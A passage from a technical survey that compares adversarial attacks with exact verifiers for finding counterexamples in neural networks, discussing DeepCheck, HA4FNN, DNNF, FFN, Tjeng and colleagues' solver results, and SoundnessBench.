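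Dropping those conditions lets the search consider more inputs but makes the formula unreliable. In the example, the formula 0.9 − x holds only up to x = 0.5. A search that ignores this limit could propose x = 1, where the formula gives −0.1. The real margin there is −0.6, so the proposal works. But if the network added the second ReLU instead of subtracting it, the formula would still give −0.1 while the real margin would be 0.4, and the proposal would fail. The search therefore has to run the network on each proposal to check it.

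Since the coefficients are slopes, extending the formula beyond its own pattern means following the gradient from the original image. FGSM does the same when it takes one large step, but it changes every pixel. Without the pattern conditions, the attack is closer to gradient methods than to SMT solving, although it still computes its slopes by symbolic execution.

Nguyễn tested both attacks on three networks. One classified MNIST digits, one classified small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and one classified handwritten letters. For each, the test used those of the first 500 training images that the network classified correctly. These are the average success rates, from 2022:

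| Attack | DeepCheck | HA4FNN |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.7% | 54.3% |
| Several pixels, best setting | 16.9% with Z3, 26.8% with SMTInterpol | 98.7% |

SMTInterpol is another SMT solver. HA4FNN's solver took about 0.4 seconds per attack.

In the one-pixel row, HA4FNN succeeded and DeepCheck found nothing on at least 53.6% of the images (54.3 minus 0.7). DeepCheck may have run out of time on some of these. On any where its solver returned UNSAT for every pixel, the answer was correct for the original pattern but did not show that the image was robust, because a one-pixel adversarial input existed.

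The gradient attack by Papernot and colleagues had already reached 97.1% on MNIST in 2015, close to HA4FNN's 98.7%, and on the harder task of producing a chosen wrong digit. The networks were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that HA4FNN brought a weak attack up to the level of existing ones, and that much of its gain over DeepCheck reflects how poorly DeepCheck did.

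### Two changes at once

To keep the comparison fair, Nguyễn gave the two attacks identical modules for translating the network, inserting the markers and running the symbolic execution. Only the module that solves the constraints differed. That is better control than most comparisons of attacks have. But the new module also solved a different problem, because it ignored the pattern conditions. Separating the two changes would take four versions of the attack, and the one-pixel results cover two of them:

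| | SMT solver | Heuristic solver |
|---|---|---|
| **Original pattern only** | 0.7% (DeepCheck) | missing |
| **Any pattern** | missing | 54.3% (HA4FNN) |

Some of the missing versions' results can be deduced. With one variable pixel and a fixed pattern, each condition in the formula is just an upper or lower bound on x. An exact solver that finishes will find a solution if one exists, so no heuristic could find more on the same formula. If a heuristic with the fixed pattern scored above 0.7%, the SMT solver must have been running out of time or failing in some other way.

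The other missing version, an exact solver free to use any pattern, would find every attackable image if it finished. Its success rate would then be at least 54.3%, because HA4FNN succeeded on that share of images. Any excess would be the share that the heuristic missed.

So if DeepCheck's solver finished its one-pixel queries, replacing it could have made the attack faster but not more successful, and the whole rise from 0.7% to 54.3% came from dropping the fixed pattern. If the solver often timed out, some of the rise came from replacing it. The summary of Nguyễn's thesis doesn't include the time limits or how often the solver reached them, so we can't tell from the reported averages how much each change contributed.

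The separation is harder when several pixels can vary. With the pattern fixed, the problem is still linear, and a solver with enough time will find a solution if one exists. Without the fixed pattern, more patterns become reachable as pixels are added, and an exact solver may have to search through many of them. A heuristic has a real chance of helping here because it can try a promising pattern without ruling out the others. The missing experiment would also take the most computation in this case.

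The experiment has become easier to run since 2022. For changes of up to five pixels, an exact tool such as FocusBranch could supply the missing exact version on Nguyễn's networks. For a single pixel, trying every possible change to each image would be enough, and would also show how far 54.3% is below the maximum.

### One exact solver against another

The several-pixel results contain a second comparison, between Z3 and SMTInterpol. Both are exact for linear conditions, so with unlimited time they should agree on which formulas have a solution. SMTInterpol nevertheless succeeded on 26.8% of images and Z3 on only 16.9%. If they had the same formulas, the fixed pattern can't explain those ten percentage points, because at least 26.8% of the images had a solution within it. The likely cause is that Z3 more often ran out of time. (Each figure is for the solver's best setting, so the formulas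 may not have matched exactly.)

The running times differ far more than the success rates. Nguyễn gives average times per image for settings labelled 1, 20 and 40, probably the number of pixels that could change.

| Setting | HA4FNN's heuristic | SMTInterpol | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 s on average over the experiment | 0.51 s | over 40 minutes |
| 20 | as above | 1.07 s | over 40 minutes |
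| 40 | as above | over 40 minutes | over 40 minutes |

At the smallest setting, replacing Z3 with SMTInterpol made the attack more than 4,700 times as fast, and replacing SMTInterpol with the heuristic saved only another 0.11 seconds. The heuristic's speed-up of 6,000 times over Z3 therefore overstates its advantage over exact solvers at this setting. At the largest setting, however, SMTInterpol's time also rose above 40 minutes, and the heuristic was much faster than both solvers.

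Forty minutes is surprisingly long for conditions that are all linear. The delay probably comes more from how the formulas were written than from searching through cases. Gopinath and colleagues warned in their 2018 paper that even one variable can strain an SMT solver, because the conditions are simple but very long when written out, and the solver has to parse and simplify them. DeepCheck shortens them by multiplying out the coefficients before it calls Z3. Z3's exact fractions can also grow very long when the program multiplies weights from several layers.

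Gopinath and colleagues inherited Z3 from Symbolic PathFinder, a tool for analysing Java programs, rather than choosing it for its speed on neural networks. They name Reluplex and linear programming as alternatives and note that linear programming suits a fixed pattern, but they worry that such solvers can give wrong answers because of numerical overflow. The experiment therefore compared the heuristic with a general-purpose solver, and its win is little evidence that it would beat solvers built for networks.

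### From ten out of ten to under one in a hundred

DeepCheck succeeded on all ten images in its developers' test and on 0.7% of the images in Nguyễn's. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the success rate on each image were 0.7%, the probability of ten successes out of ten would be about 3 × 10⁻²². The networks, the images or the procedure must have differed in some important way.

One possible reason for the low rate is that the later version of DeepCheck tried only some of the pixels. The original test tried all 784 pixels in each of ten images, and 126 of the 7,840 worked. An attack that picked one pixel at random from each image would therefore have succeeded about 1.6% of the time, which is not far from 0.7%. With the best ranking, however, the first pixel was enough for four of the ten images. A limit on the number of pixels would therefore explain the low rate only if the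 later version ranked them badly or not at all.

The size of the networks may matter too. If nine neurons change state at evenly spaced values as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, each pattern covers a tenth of the pixel's range. With 99 such neurons, each pattern covers a hundredth, and DeepCheck can barely move the pixel before it has to stop. The original network had only ten neurons per layer. A larger network would usually leave DeepCheck less room, but it would not restrict an attack that ignores the pattern. This explanation would fit both results, but confirming it would require running DeepCheck on networks of several sizes.

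The ten original images may also have been unusually easy to attack. Gopinath and colleagues don't explain how they chose them, and a network with 92% accuracy is likely to have many images near a class boundary. Nguyễn used the first 500 images, which makes a favourable selection less likely. Both tests used the networks' training images, so neither measures how well the attacks work on new ones.

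A missing limit on pixel values is a less likely explanation. The 2019 paper's formula omits the legal range, so the solver could have returned impossible pixel values. But the 2018 version includes the range and reports the same number of attackable pixels for each digit as the 2019 paper.

Finally, Nguyễn had to reimplement DeepCheck for the comparison so that the two attacks could share modules. A new implementation can be weaker than the original, as Cinà and colleagues found with library versions of well-known attacks. A simple check would have been to run the new version on the original network and ten images, where it should find the same 126 pixels.

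### Keeping the solver, leaving the pattern

Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", drops the fixed pattern but keeps the solver, using it to move from one pattern to another. The tester runs a program on a concrete input and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses one condition, keeps the ones before it, and uses a solver to find an input that takes the new path. It runs that input and repeats the process with the new branches.

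Sun and colleagues brought the technique to neural networks in 2018 with DeepConcolic. Their main aim was coverage, so the tool uses gradients and constraint solving to look for inputs that activate neurons earlier tests left inactive. It produces adversarial inputs as a by-product. *NeuroSPF* (2021) describes a tool that translates networks into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder can analyse them. The tool can generate adversarial inputs, analyse robustness and work out conditions under which a network behaves in a given way.

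*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extends PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to search directly for adversarial inputs to several kinds of network. PyCT makes a few pixels variable and fixes the rest. It picks the variable pixels at random or with DeepSHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. If the original image produces the branch conditions a, b and c in that order, PyCT adds the queries "not a", "a and not b", and "a and b and not c" to its list. Whenever the solver finds an input that satisfies a query, PyCT runs the network on it. If the class has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise PyCT adds queries from the new input's branches to the list and continues.

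DeepCheck's formula requires a wrong class and forbids a new pattern. PyCT's queries require a new branch but don't mention the class, so the solver may return an input that isn't adversarial even when the new pattern contains many that are. In the example with one pixel, PyCT would start from 0.3 and request an input with x ≤ 0.1. The solver might return 0, where the margin is 0.8. The next query requires x > 0.5, and the solver might return 0.6, where the margin is 0.2. No other combination of branches is possible, so PyCT would stop without finding an adversarial input, although every x above 0.7 is adversarial and has the same pattern as 0.6. PyCT's failure to find an adversarial input therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, even though an exact solver answered every query. Adding the wrong class to each query would fix this.

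Smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which some networks use in place of ReLU, cause a further loss because they involve exponentials, which the solver can't process symbolically. Once a value has passed through an exponential, PyCT treats it as a fixed number, so later layers produce no more conditions on it. Yu and colleagues add artificial branches before this point to give the solver something to vary. In their worked example, which uses a small recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step), one of these branches leads the solver to change an input from −0.8 to −10.28. The probability of the original class falls from 0.681 to 0.552, but the classification stays the same. The example sets no limit on how far the input may move. Used this way, the SMT solver is one component of a heuristic search, generating varied inputs to test on the network.

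### A replacement in the other direction

Docena and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Neural Network Attacks Using Constraint Solvers*, use an SMT solver to find "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose output changes if someone has tampered with the network's weights. The network's owner can run such an input from time to time and compare the result with the original one. Earlier work searched for these inputs with gradients. Docena and colleagues use a solver partly because it doesn't need a convex search space, which is one where the straight line between any two points stays inside the space.

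A perfect sensitive sample would have to give a different output on every network whose weights differ from the original's. Requiring one input to work for all possible changes makes the solver's problem much harder, so Docena and colleagues consider only the changes produced by a common type of attack, such as a Trojan, which plants hidden behaviour in the network. The solver's answer is then exact for that type of tampering but does not cover others, much as DeepCheck's answer is exact for one activation pattern.

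## Attacks and verifiers run on the same properties

The DeepCheck experiment replaced one part of one attack. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues compared finished tools instead. They ran six falsifiers and four verifiers on the same networks and properties and counted the counterexamples each one found. They first had to solve the problem that most attacks can only try to change the class a network predicts, while many safety properties don't mention classes.

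### Turning a safety rule into two classes

Shriver and colleagues' tool, DNNF, adds layers to the end of a network that sort its outputs into two classes, "kept" and "broken". An ordinary attack can then search for an input that the extended network classifies as "broken".

Take the earlier DroNet rule: if the collision probability P is at most 0.1, the steering angle S must stay within 5 degrees of zero. An image can break this rule with S above 5 or with S below −5, and DNNF builds a separate network for each case. For S above 5, the added layers compute

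v = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S)

Each term is the distance still to go before the image meets one of the conditions for a violation. The score for "kept" is v, and the score for "broken" is always zero. An image with P = 0.3 and S = 3 gives v = 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, so its class is "kept". An image with P = 0.05 and S = 6 gives v = 0, which is a tie, and DNNF counts ties as violations. Since v can't fall below zero, every violation is a tie. (An angle of exactly 5 degrees would also give zero, although the rule allows it, so DNNF replaces the 5 with the next larger number that the computer can represent.)

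A gradient attack computes the gradient of v with respect to the pixels by backpropagating through the added layers and DroNet. The sum mixes degrees with probabilities, so the choice of units affects the search. Measuring S in radians would make its term 57 times smaller and could change the direction of the attack.

DNNF gives every attack inputs between 0 and 1, so it also adds a layer at the front that rescales them to the range in the property. In one ACAS Xu property, an input runs from 0.6 to 0.68, so the layer turns the attack's number z into 0.6 + 0.08z.

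Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network can break the rule exactly when at least one of the new networks assigns some input to the class "broken". A verifier can therefore use the new networks too. The method covers every property in 16 of the 17 benchmarks they examined. The exception is a cruise-control benchmark whose property describes behaviour over time. The program fully handles 13 of the 17.

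### Six falsifiers against four verifiers

Five of the six falsifiers were gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD, L-BFGS, DeepFool and BIM), and the sixth, TensorFuzz, was a fuzzer. BIM (the basic iterative method) repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest class boundary. Shriver and colleagues kept the attacks' default settings and ran each attack once, except PGD, which starts from random points and could restart until it succeeded or ran out of time.

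The verifiers were Reluplex and Planet, from 2017, and ERAN and Neurify, from 2018. Current verifiers are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform. Each run was limited to eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and one hour.

The table gives the number of problems in three of the benchmarks, and how many violations the tools of each kind found between them.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Verifiers | Falsifiers |
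|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (steers a car) | 30,000 | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet (steers a drone) | 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The verifiers did best on a fourth benchmark, the small ACAS Xu networks. Shriver and colleagues excluded the problems already known to have no counterexample, leaving 37. Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers, but the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. Across all the benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. On DAVE, the falsifiers were about ten times as fast as the verifiers when both succeeded.

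The verifiers' totals depend heavily on Neurify. ERAN and Planet found no violations on any benchmark, and Reluplex found them only on ACAS Xu, so Neurify found all 33 on DAVE and all 17 on MNIST. The falsifiers' totals combine results from several tools. On DAVE, BIM found the most violations of any single falsifier, with 74, followed by PGD with 73 and FGSM with 69.

FGSM takes only one step, so most of the DAVE problems were easy for an attack. The falsifiers found 82 violations, including all 33 that Neurify found. No tool settled the other 18 problems, which may have no counterexamples or may have some that all ten tools missed.

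The MNIST and DroNet properties apply to every possible image, not just to slightly altered real ones. One MNIST property, for instance, requires the scores for two digits to be closer to each other than either is to the score for a third. A counterexample may be an image of random noise, which violates the property but is weaker evidence of a practical fault than a slightly altered real image would be.

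A fifth benchmark uses 291 problems to test whether two CIFAR-10 networks always give the same answer. One network has 62,464 neurons and the other more than 588,000. None of the verifiers could handle the combined network, so the results compare only the falsifiers. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other tool found.

### One driving network at two sizes

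The DAVE problems also test scale, because they apply the same 50 properties to two versions of the network. The larger is DAVE-2, which has 13 layers, according to *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019). The smaller is a reduced version from Neurify's benchmark.

| Verifier | 10,277 neurons | 82,669 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | could not run | could not run |
| Planet | 50 timeouts | 50 timeouts |
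| ERAN | finished, but decided nothing | 34 timeouts, no violations |
| Neurify | 33 violations, 17 timeouts | ran out of memory, no violations |

The falsifiers' median time to a violation was 20.2 seconds on the smaller network and 20.7 on the larger. These times include rewriting the property, and fixed work of this kind probably took up most of the 20 seconds, so the medians don't show whether a gradient step takes longer on the larger network. The medians also cover only successful searches, and fewer falsifiers succeeded on the larger network. Three falsifiers still found violations on the larger network, where no verifier found any.

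DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller network but none on the larger. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its default settings were the cause, but they didn't test others. Someone who ran only DeepFool might have concluded that the larger network was much safer, but the BIM and PGD results show that it wasn't.

TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks take five inputs, but it found no violations on either DAVE network, which takes 30,000. Shriver and colleagues think random fuzzing can't cover so many dimensions. That is probably only part of the reason, because TensorFuzz also found violations of all 20 MNIST properties, on networks that take 784 inputs. The MNIST properties cover every possible image, so violations may fill a large share of the space, while the DAVE properties cover only small changes to particular images.

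### Why the verifiers lost

The verifiers failed for three different reasons, and only one of them concerns how hard an exact search is.

DroNet contains residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers, and none of the four verifiers could process them. The verifiers' score of 0 against the attacks' 10 therefore shows that the attacks worked on more kinds of network, but it doesn't show that they search better. Reluplex failed on DAVE for a similar reason: it doesn't support convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the image.

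Better conversion software can fix many such failures. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, describe a program that rewrites networks and properties into forms that verifiers accept. For example, it merges batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the preceding layer without changing the network's outputs. They paired 13 verifiers with 19 benchmarks and judged that 223 of the pairs could work in principle. Of these, 68 worked without the program and 166 worked with it. The verifier nnenum went from working on one benchmark to working on 13. The conversion changes which problems a verifier can accept, but not how it searches. The comparison with the falsifiers already used DNNV, so conversion had not fixed the DroNet failures.

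Planet timed out on every DAVE problem, and Neurify ran out of memory on the larger network. These failures reflect how much time and memory exact search needs. Planet's poor record is also partly due to crashes, which occurred on almost a fifth of the problems.

ERAN only calculates bounds on the network's outputs, so it cannot produce a counterexample when those bounds are too loose for a proof. In an example on one ACAS Xu network, included in the software that Shriver and colleagues published with their study, PGD and ERAN each took 2.6 seconds, and PGD returned SAT while ERAN returned "unknown". ERAN scores zero on a count of violations however well it works, and all six falsifiers would score zero on a count of proofs.

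The fairest test of the searches is the comparison with Neurify on the smaller DAVE network. Neurify could run on that network, looks for counterexamples as well as proofs, and had an hour for each problem. It found 33 violations, and four of the six falsifiers each found more. This is good evidence that attacks were better than a 2018 verifier at finding violations on a network of this size, though it covers only one verifier and one benchmark.

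### Random sampling on five inputs

The ACAS Xu networks have so few inputs that a heuristic can do well without gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* compares its sampling program, FFN, with Neurify and nnenum. FFN picks one of the network's outputs to raise or lower, and uses that output to decide which samples to keep as it narrows the region. If a property forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score, FFN searches for inputs that raise that score.

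FFN ran 100 times on each problem, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. The published times cover 43 problems on which it found a counterexample in more than 90 of those runs.

| | FFN | Neurify | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Longest time when it succeeded | 19 s | 55 s | 50 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 2 | 0 |

FFN was usually the fastest, but nnenum took 0.1 seconds on one problem where FFN took 5, and 1 second on another where FFN took 8. Neurify was also faster than FFN on two problems. The exact tools had improved greatly since 2017, when Reluplex averaged 39 minutes per violation on the property that most of these problems concern.

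Many of the problems were very easy. FFN draws 150 random inputs before it narrows any range, and on 25 of the 43 problems it needed fewer than 150 inputs on average. It usually solved those 25 by random sampling alone, so they show little about the value of directing the search. On six problems, the first input was a counterexample. Three of the six concern the rule about head-on approaches, which Reluplex had proved for all 42 networks the rule applies to, so these violations must be on the other three networks.

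The choice of problems also favours FFN, because the table leaves out those where it was less reliable. Both FFN and nnenum found a violation of the rule that "strong left" and "strong right" must never have the lowest score, but this problem isn't among the 43. FFN may be less reliable on it because it tries to lower only the score for "strong right", so it would find a violation involving "strong left" only by chance.

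The two studies seem to disagree about Neurify, which often beat the falsifiers in Shriver and colleagues' tests but usually lost to FFN in the other study. Fixed overhead may explain much of this. Both studies include the same property on the same ACAS Xu network, and their times for it differ widely, though they were measured on different computers.

| Tool | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FFN | SAT | 0.02 s |
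| Neurify | SAT | 0.1 s |
| PGD, run through DNNF | SAT | 2.6 s |
| nnenum | SAT | 5 s |

FFN needed only about 90 random inputs here, so finding a counterexample takes almost no computation. PGD probably spent most of its 2.6 seconds on preparation. On networks this small, a ranking by time may depend more on how quickly each program starts than on how well it searches.

FFN found no violation of another property on any of the 45 networks but couldn't rule one out. nnenum proved that none existed. FFN took about four and a half hours to search all 450 combinations of network and property. Its successful searches usually took well under a second, so nearly all of that time went on searches that found nothing. The study suggests running FFN first, then using a complete verifier on the problems it leaves unresolved. This saves time when violations are common but adds as much as a minute to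 every problem that has none.

### Searching for faults in simulated machines

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use both attacks and verifiers to search for unsafe behavior in software-controlled machines, such as a car's automatic transmission. They simulate the machine many times and train a ReLU network to imitate it. Given the starting state, the control inputs and a time, the network predicts the machine's state at that time. An attack or a verifier then looks for inputs for which the network predicts an unsafe state.

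The network only approximates the machine, so a counterexample for the network may not work on the machine. Kundu and colleagues therefore test each one in the simulator. If the simulated machine stays safe, they exclude that input and search again. For the same reason, a verifier's proof that the network never reaches an unsafe state would not prove that the machine is safe.

They tried four attacks and three verifiers, and reported results for the fastest attack, PGD, and the fastest verifier, nnenum. Each had ten runs per problem, with an hour and 6 GB of memory. The times below are averages over successful runs and include the simulator check, but not network training, which took up to 4.3 hours.

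| Problem | PGD | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| Two tanks, rule 1 | 151 s | 2 s |
| Two tanks, rule 2 | 997 s | 4 s |
| Oscillator, rule 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Navigation, rule 1 | 1,096 s, in 5 of 10 runs | timeout |
| Navigation, rule 2 | 17 s, in 7 of 10 runs | timeout |

In the second row, the exact tool found a counterexample more than 200 times as fast as the attack. nnenum did well there but failed on the navigation problems, though the two networks are almost the same size, with 992 hidden neurons in the two-tank network and 1,008 in the navigation network. The navigation violations were rare, however, with fewer than one in a thousand random simulations breaking either of the two rules in the table.

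Kundu and colleagues conclude that nnenum is faster on most problems and that PGD can succeed on hard ones where nnenum fails. Their detailed results support the second conclusion better than the first. PGD solved 14 problems, and nnenum solved 11 of them. Of those 11, nnenum was faster on six and PGD on five. Excluding the time for the simulator check, PGD was faster on six.

A third method did better than both. It builds a decision tree from the simulations, uses it to identify conditions that tend to lead to violations, and runs more simulations under those conditions. It found violations in 23 of the 24 problems that the network method could express. The decision tree is also a heuristic, but the method tests every candidate directly in the simulator, so errors in a network can't affect the search.

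### Newer verifiers against PGD

In one comparison, the verifiers found as many violations as the attack and also produced proofs. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong et al., 2026) tests a radio system made of three networks. One compresses an image into a few numbers for transmission, another reconstructs the image, and a third classifies it. The paper tests whether an attacker can change the final class by adding limited noise to the transmitted numbers.

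α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two leading verifiers in the 2025 competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, checked 600 properties. They matched the PGD attack at finding violations and proved 263 of the properties.

Proofs became much rarer as the number of transmitted values grew. The verifiers proved half of the properties with 16 values, but with 64, nearly all the properties either had a violation or remained undecided.

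Le and colleagues first calculate limits that contain all the noise the attacker's program can generate, and the verifiers then search everything within those limits. A proof therefore covers every attack the program could make. But the limits may also include noise the program can't generate, so this attacker may be unable to cause some of the violations.

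## Tests in which the right answer is known

Comparing tools with each other exposes a missed counterexample only when another tool finds it. In Shriver and colleagues' study, all ten tools failed on 18 driving problems, so nobody can tell how many of those problems have counterexamples that the tools missed.

Researchers can get around this by using networks small enough for an exact solver to find the answer for every input, or by building problems whose answers they know in advance.

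### Counting what PGD missed

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer solver on the 10,000 MNIST test images. On several networks, the solver finished on every image, so the exact number of attackable images is known for those networks.

The table covers four networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. Each network was trained to be robust to changes of the size in the first column and tested with changes of that size. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and exclude images that the network misclassified before any change.

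| Largest change per pixel | Attackable images | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD | Solver's mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) | 5.1 s |

PGD found no adversarial input that the solver missed. In the last row, PGD alone would have given the network's accuracy under attack as 60.8%, but the true figure was 51.0%.

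A careful attacker today would probably get lower miss rates than these. Tjeng and colleagues gave PGD one random start per image in a follow-up analysis, and probably did the same in the main test. More restarts or AutoAttack, which appeared three years later, would probably have found some of the adversarial inputs that PGD missed.

The solver was fast here partly because the networks' training had made robustness easy to prove. It did much worse on a network with only 500 ReLUs that was trained differently, averaging 312 seconds per image and timing out on 16% of them. PGD found 733 attackable images, and the solver found 1,018. If every image on which the solver timed out is attackable, the total is 2,663. PGD's success rate on attackable images could therefore be from 28% to 72%.

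The choice of solver also matters. Tjeng and colleagues normally used the commercial solver Gurobi, but also tried two free ones, Cbc and GLPK, on the network in the first row of the table.

| Search | Found, of 249 attackable images | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 249 | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 241 | 18.9 s |
| PGD | 222 | not reported |
| GLPK | 161 | 35.8 s |

GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the test images. Many of those images must have had adversarial inputs, because GLPK found fewer than PGD did.

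### Misses near the edge of the region

For each attackable image, Tjeng and colleagues also calculated the smallest change that would fool the network. PGD nearly always succeeded when that change was small, but its success rate fell sharply when the change was almost as large as the region allowed.

They attribute this to the number of starting points from which a gradient run reaches an adversarial input. Few do when the nearest adversarial input is just inside the edge of the region. More do when it is close to the original image, because adversarial inputs then tend to fill more of the region.

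Tjeng and colleagues concluded from this that someone could train a network so that most of its adversarial inputs lie just inside the edge. The network would then appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it was not.

### How far an attack is from the minimum

The smallest successful change is also a benchmark for attacks that try to keep their changes small. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used it to test a gradient attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attack lowers the sum of two numbers: the distance from the original image, and a penalty that stays positive until the chosen wrong class has the highest score.

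The test used a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues picked ten images and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits, 90 searches in all. They repeated the searches on a second version of the network, trained on adversarial images.

Each search began with the attack's result and used Reluplex to narrow the range. Suppose the attack succeeds at a distance of 0.042. The minimum is then between 0 and 0.042, so Reluplex looks for an adversarial input within 0.021. UNSAT means the minimum is above 0.021, and SAT gives a new, closer adversarial input. The search stops when the range is narrower than 0.001, which takes about six calls in this case.

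| Network | Distance measure | Searches finished | Attack's average | Exact minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained on adversarial images | Largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on adversarial images | Sum of pixel changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(For the ordinary network and the sum of pixel changes, only six searches finished.)

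Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative gradient attacks come close to the best possible result, and on average they did. But in many cases the exact minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. On the second network, the gaps for images of a 9 ranged from 21% to 47%. In the worst cases, the attack had followed the initial slope away from the nearest adversarial input and towards a more distant one. Taking a small step in the right direction before the attack began fixed this, but random steps did not help much, so restarts would not have closed these gaps.

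When the region has a fixed size, an attack can fail even if the smallest change it can find is only slightly larger than the exact minimum. For example, if the region allows changes of up to 0.04, the exact minimum is 0.038 and the attack's best result is 0.042, the attack fails even though the region contains an adversarial input.

The gaps are known only for the searches that finished, and more than half of the 90 searches on the ordinary network did not finish. The average gap over all 90 was 6.0%, but this figure is too low because Reluplex ran out of time before reducing many of the distances to the minimum. Carlini and colleagues do not report how long the searches took.

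The researchers also used the exact minimum distance to test a defence against every possible attack. For 35 searches that finished on both networks, training on adversarial images raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack alone rose by a factor of 4.3, so they gave nearly the same estimate of the improvement even though they were longer than the true minimums. In seven of the 35 cases, the training reduced the minimum, by 12.8% on average.

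### Improving on an attack without finding the minimum

A solver can find an adversarial input closer than the one an attack found, without finding the closest one. Wu and colleagues built a search that starts with a relaxed formula, in which a neuron's output may differ from the ReLU of its sum, and then tries to reduce the total of these differences, called the sum of infeasibilities. When the total reaches zero, every neuron is consistent, and the solver has a real adversarial input. Unlike Reluplex, which can cycle between repairs, this search always works to reduce a single total. It splits the problem into cases when it gets stuck, so it remains complete.

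Wu and colleagues applied it to distances that AutoAttack had found, and it found adversarial inputs closer to the original. Each of these inputs proves that AutoAttack had not reached the minimum distance, but does not establish what the minimum is. That would take an UNSAT answer for a slightly smaller region.

### Old benchmarks with new answers

As solvers improve, some ordinary benchmarks become tests with known answers. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had taken Reluplex hours or days in 2017. According to Kaulen and colleagues, 47 of the problems have a counterexample and 139 have none. We can therefore calculate the other tools' success rates at finding counterexamples out of 47. PyRAT and CORA each found 46, SobolBox 43 and NNV 39.

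This works only where the solvers finish. On another 2025 benchmark, of ReLU networks with seven layers of 250 neurons and short time limits, α,β-CROWN settled the most problems but left 27 of 180 undecided.

### Planting a counterexample

The second way is to choose the adversarial input first and build the test around it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe, which requires regions that certainly contain an adversarial input. Verifiers usually run a quick attack before attempting a proof, so the planted input also had to be hard for an attack to find.

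They generated random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. For half of the inputs, they picked a hidden counterexample by moving every number up or down by at least 98% of the permitted amount. This puts the counterexample close to a corner of the permitted region, where Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that PGD is weakest.

The training then had two conflicting aims. One part of the loss pushed the network to misclassify the planted inputs, but only until the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted inputs easier to find. The other part trained the network to resist adversarial inputs found by PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training. The network tended to become vulnerable to old attacks again as it learned to resist new ones, so each round of training also used the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds.

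After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They dropped any planted case in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained.

The misclassified inputs lie in tiny regions. In one network, where each input value could change by up to 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average about 0.00026 from the planted counterexample. A gradient search has to land almost exactly on such a region, and the network has been trained so that the surrounding gradients don't lead there.

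The verifiers also missed most of the planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues tested 2023 and 2024 versions of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou, with 100 seconds per problem. PyRAT found none of the counterexamples, and no tool found any in the vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). The highest rate for any type of network was 65%, by α,β-CROWN on networks that use the sigmoid function. That figure averages the rates for two networks, one with a single counterexample and one with ten, and α,β-CROWN found four of the 11. The tools usually timed out on most of the ReLU networks, but software faults led three tools to wrongly report some of the other planted regions as proven safe.

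When a strong attack failed to find an adversarial input, an exact solver rarely found one within 100 seconds, so an attacker with that time limit would have gained little by switching to a solver.

The benchmark can't be used to compare the success rates of attacks and verifiers. Zhou and colleagues kept only cases in which PGD and AutoAttack had failed, so both attacks score zero on the 206 cases.

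### Logic puzzles with known solutions

Edoardo Manino based the SAT ReLU benchmark, which he proposed for the competition, on the link between networks and logic puzzles that makes verification NP-complete. Kaulen and colleagues report that he generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable.

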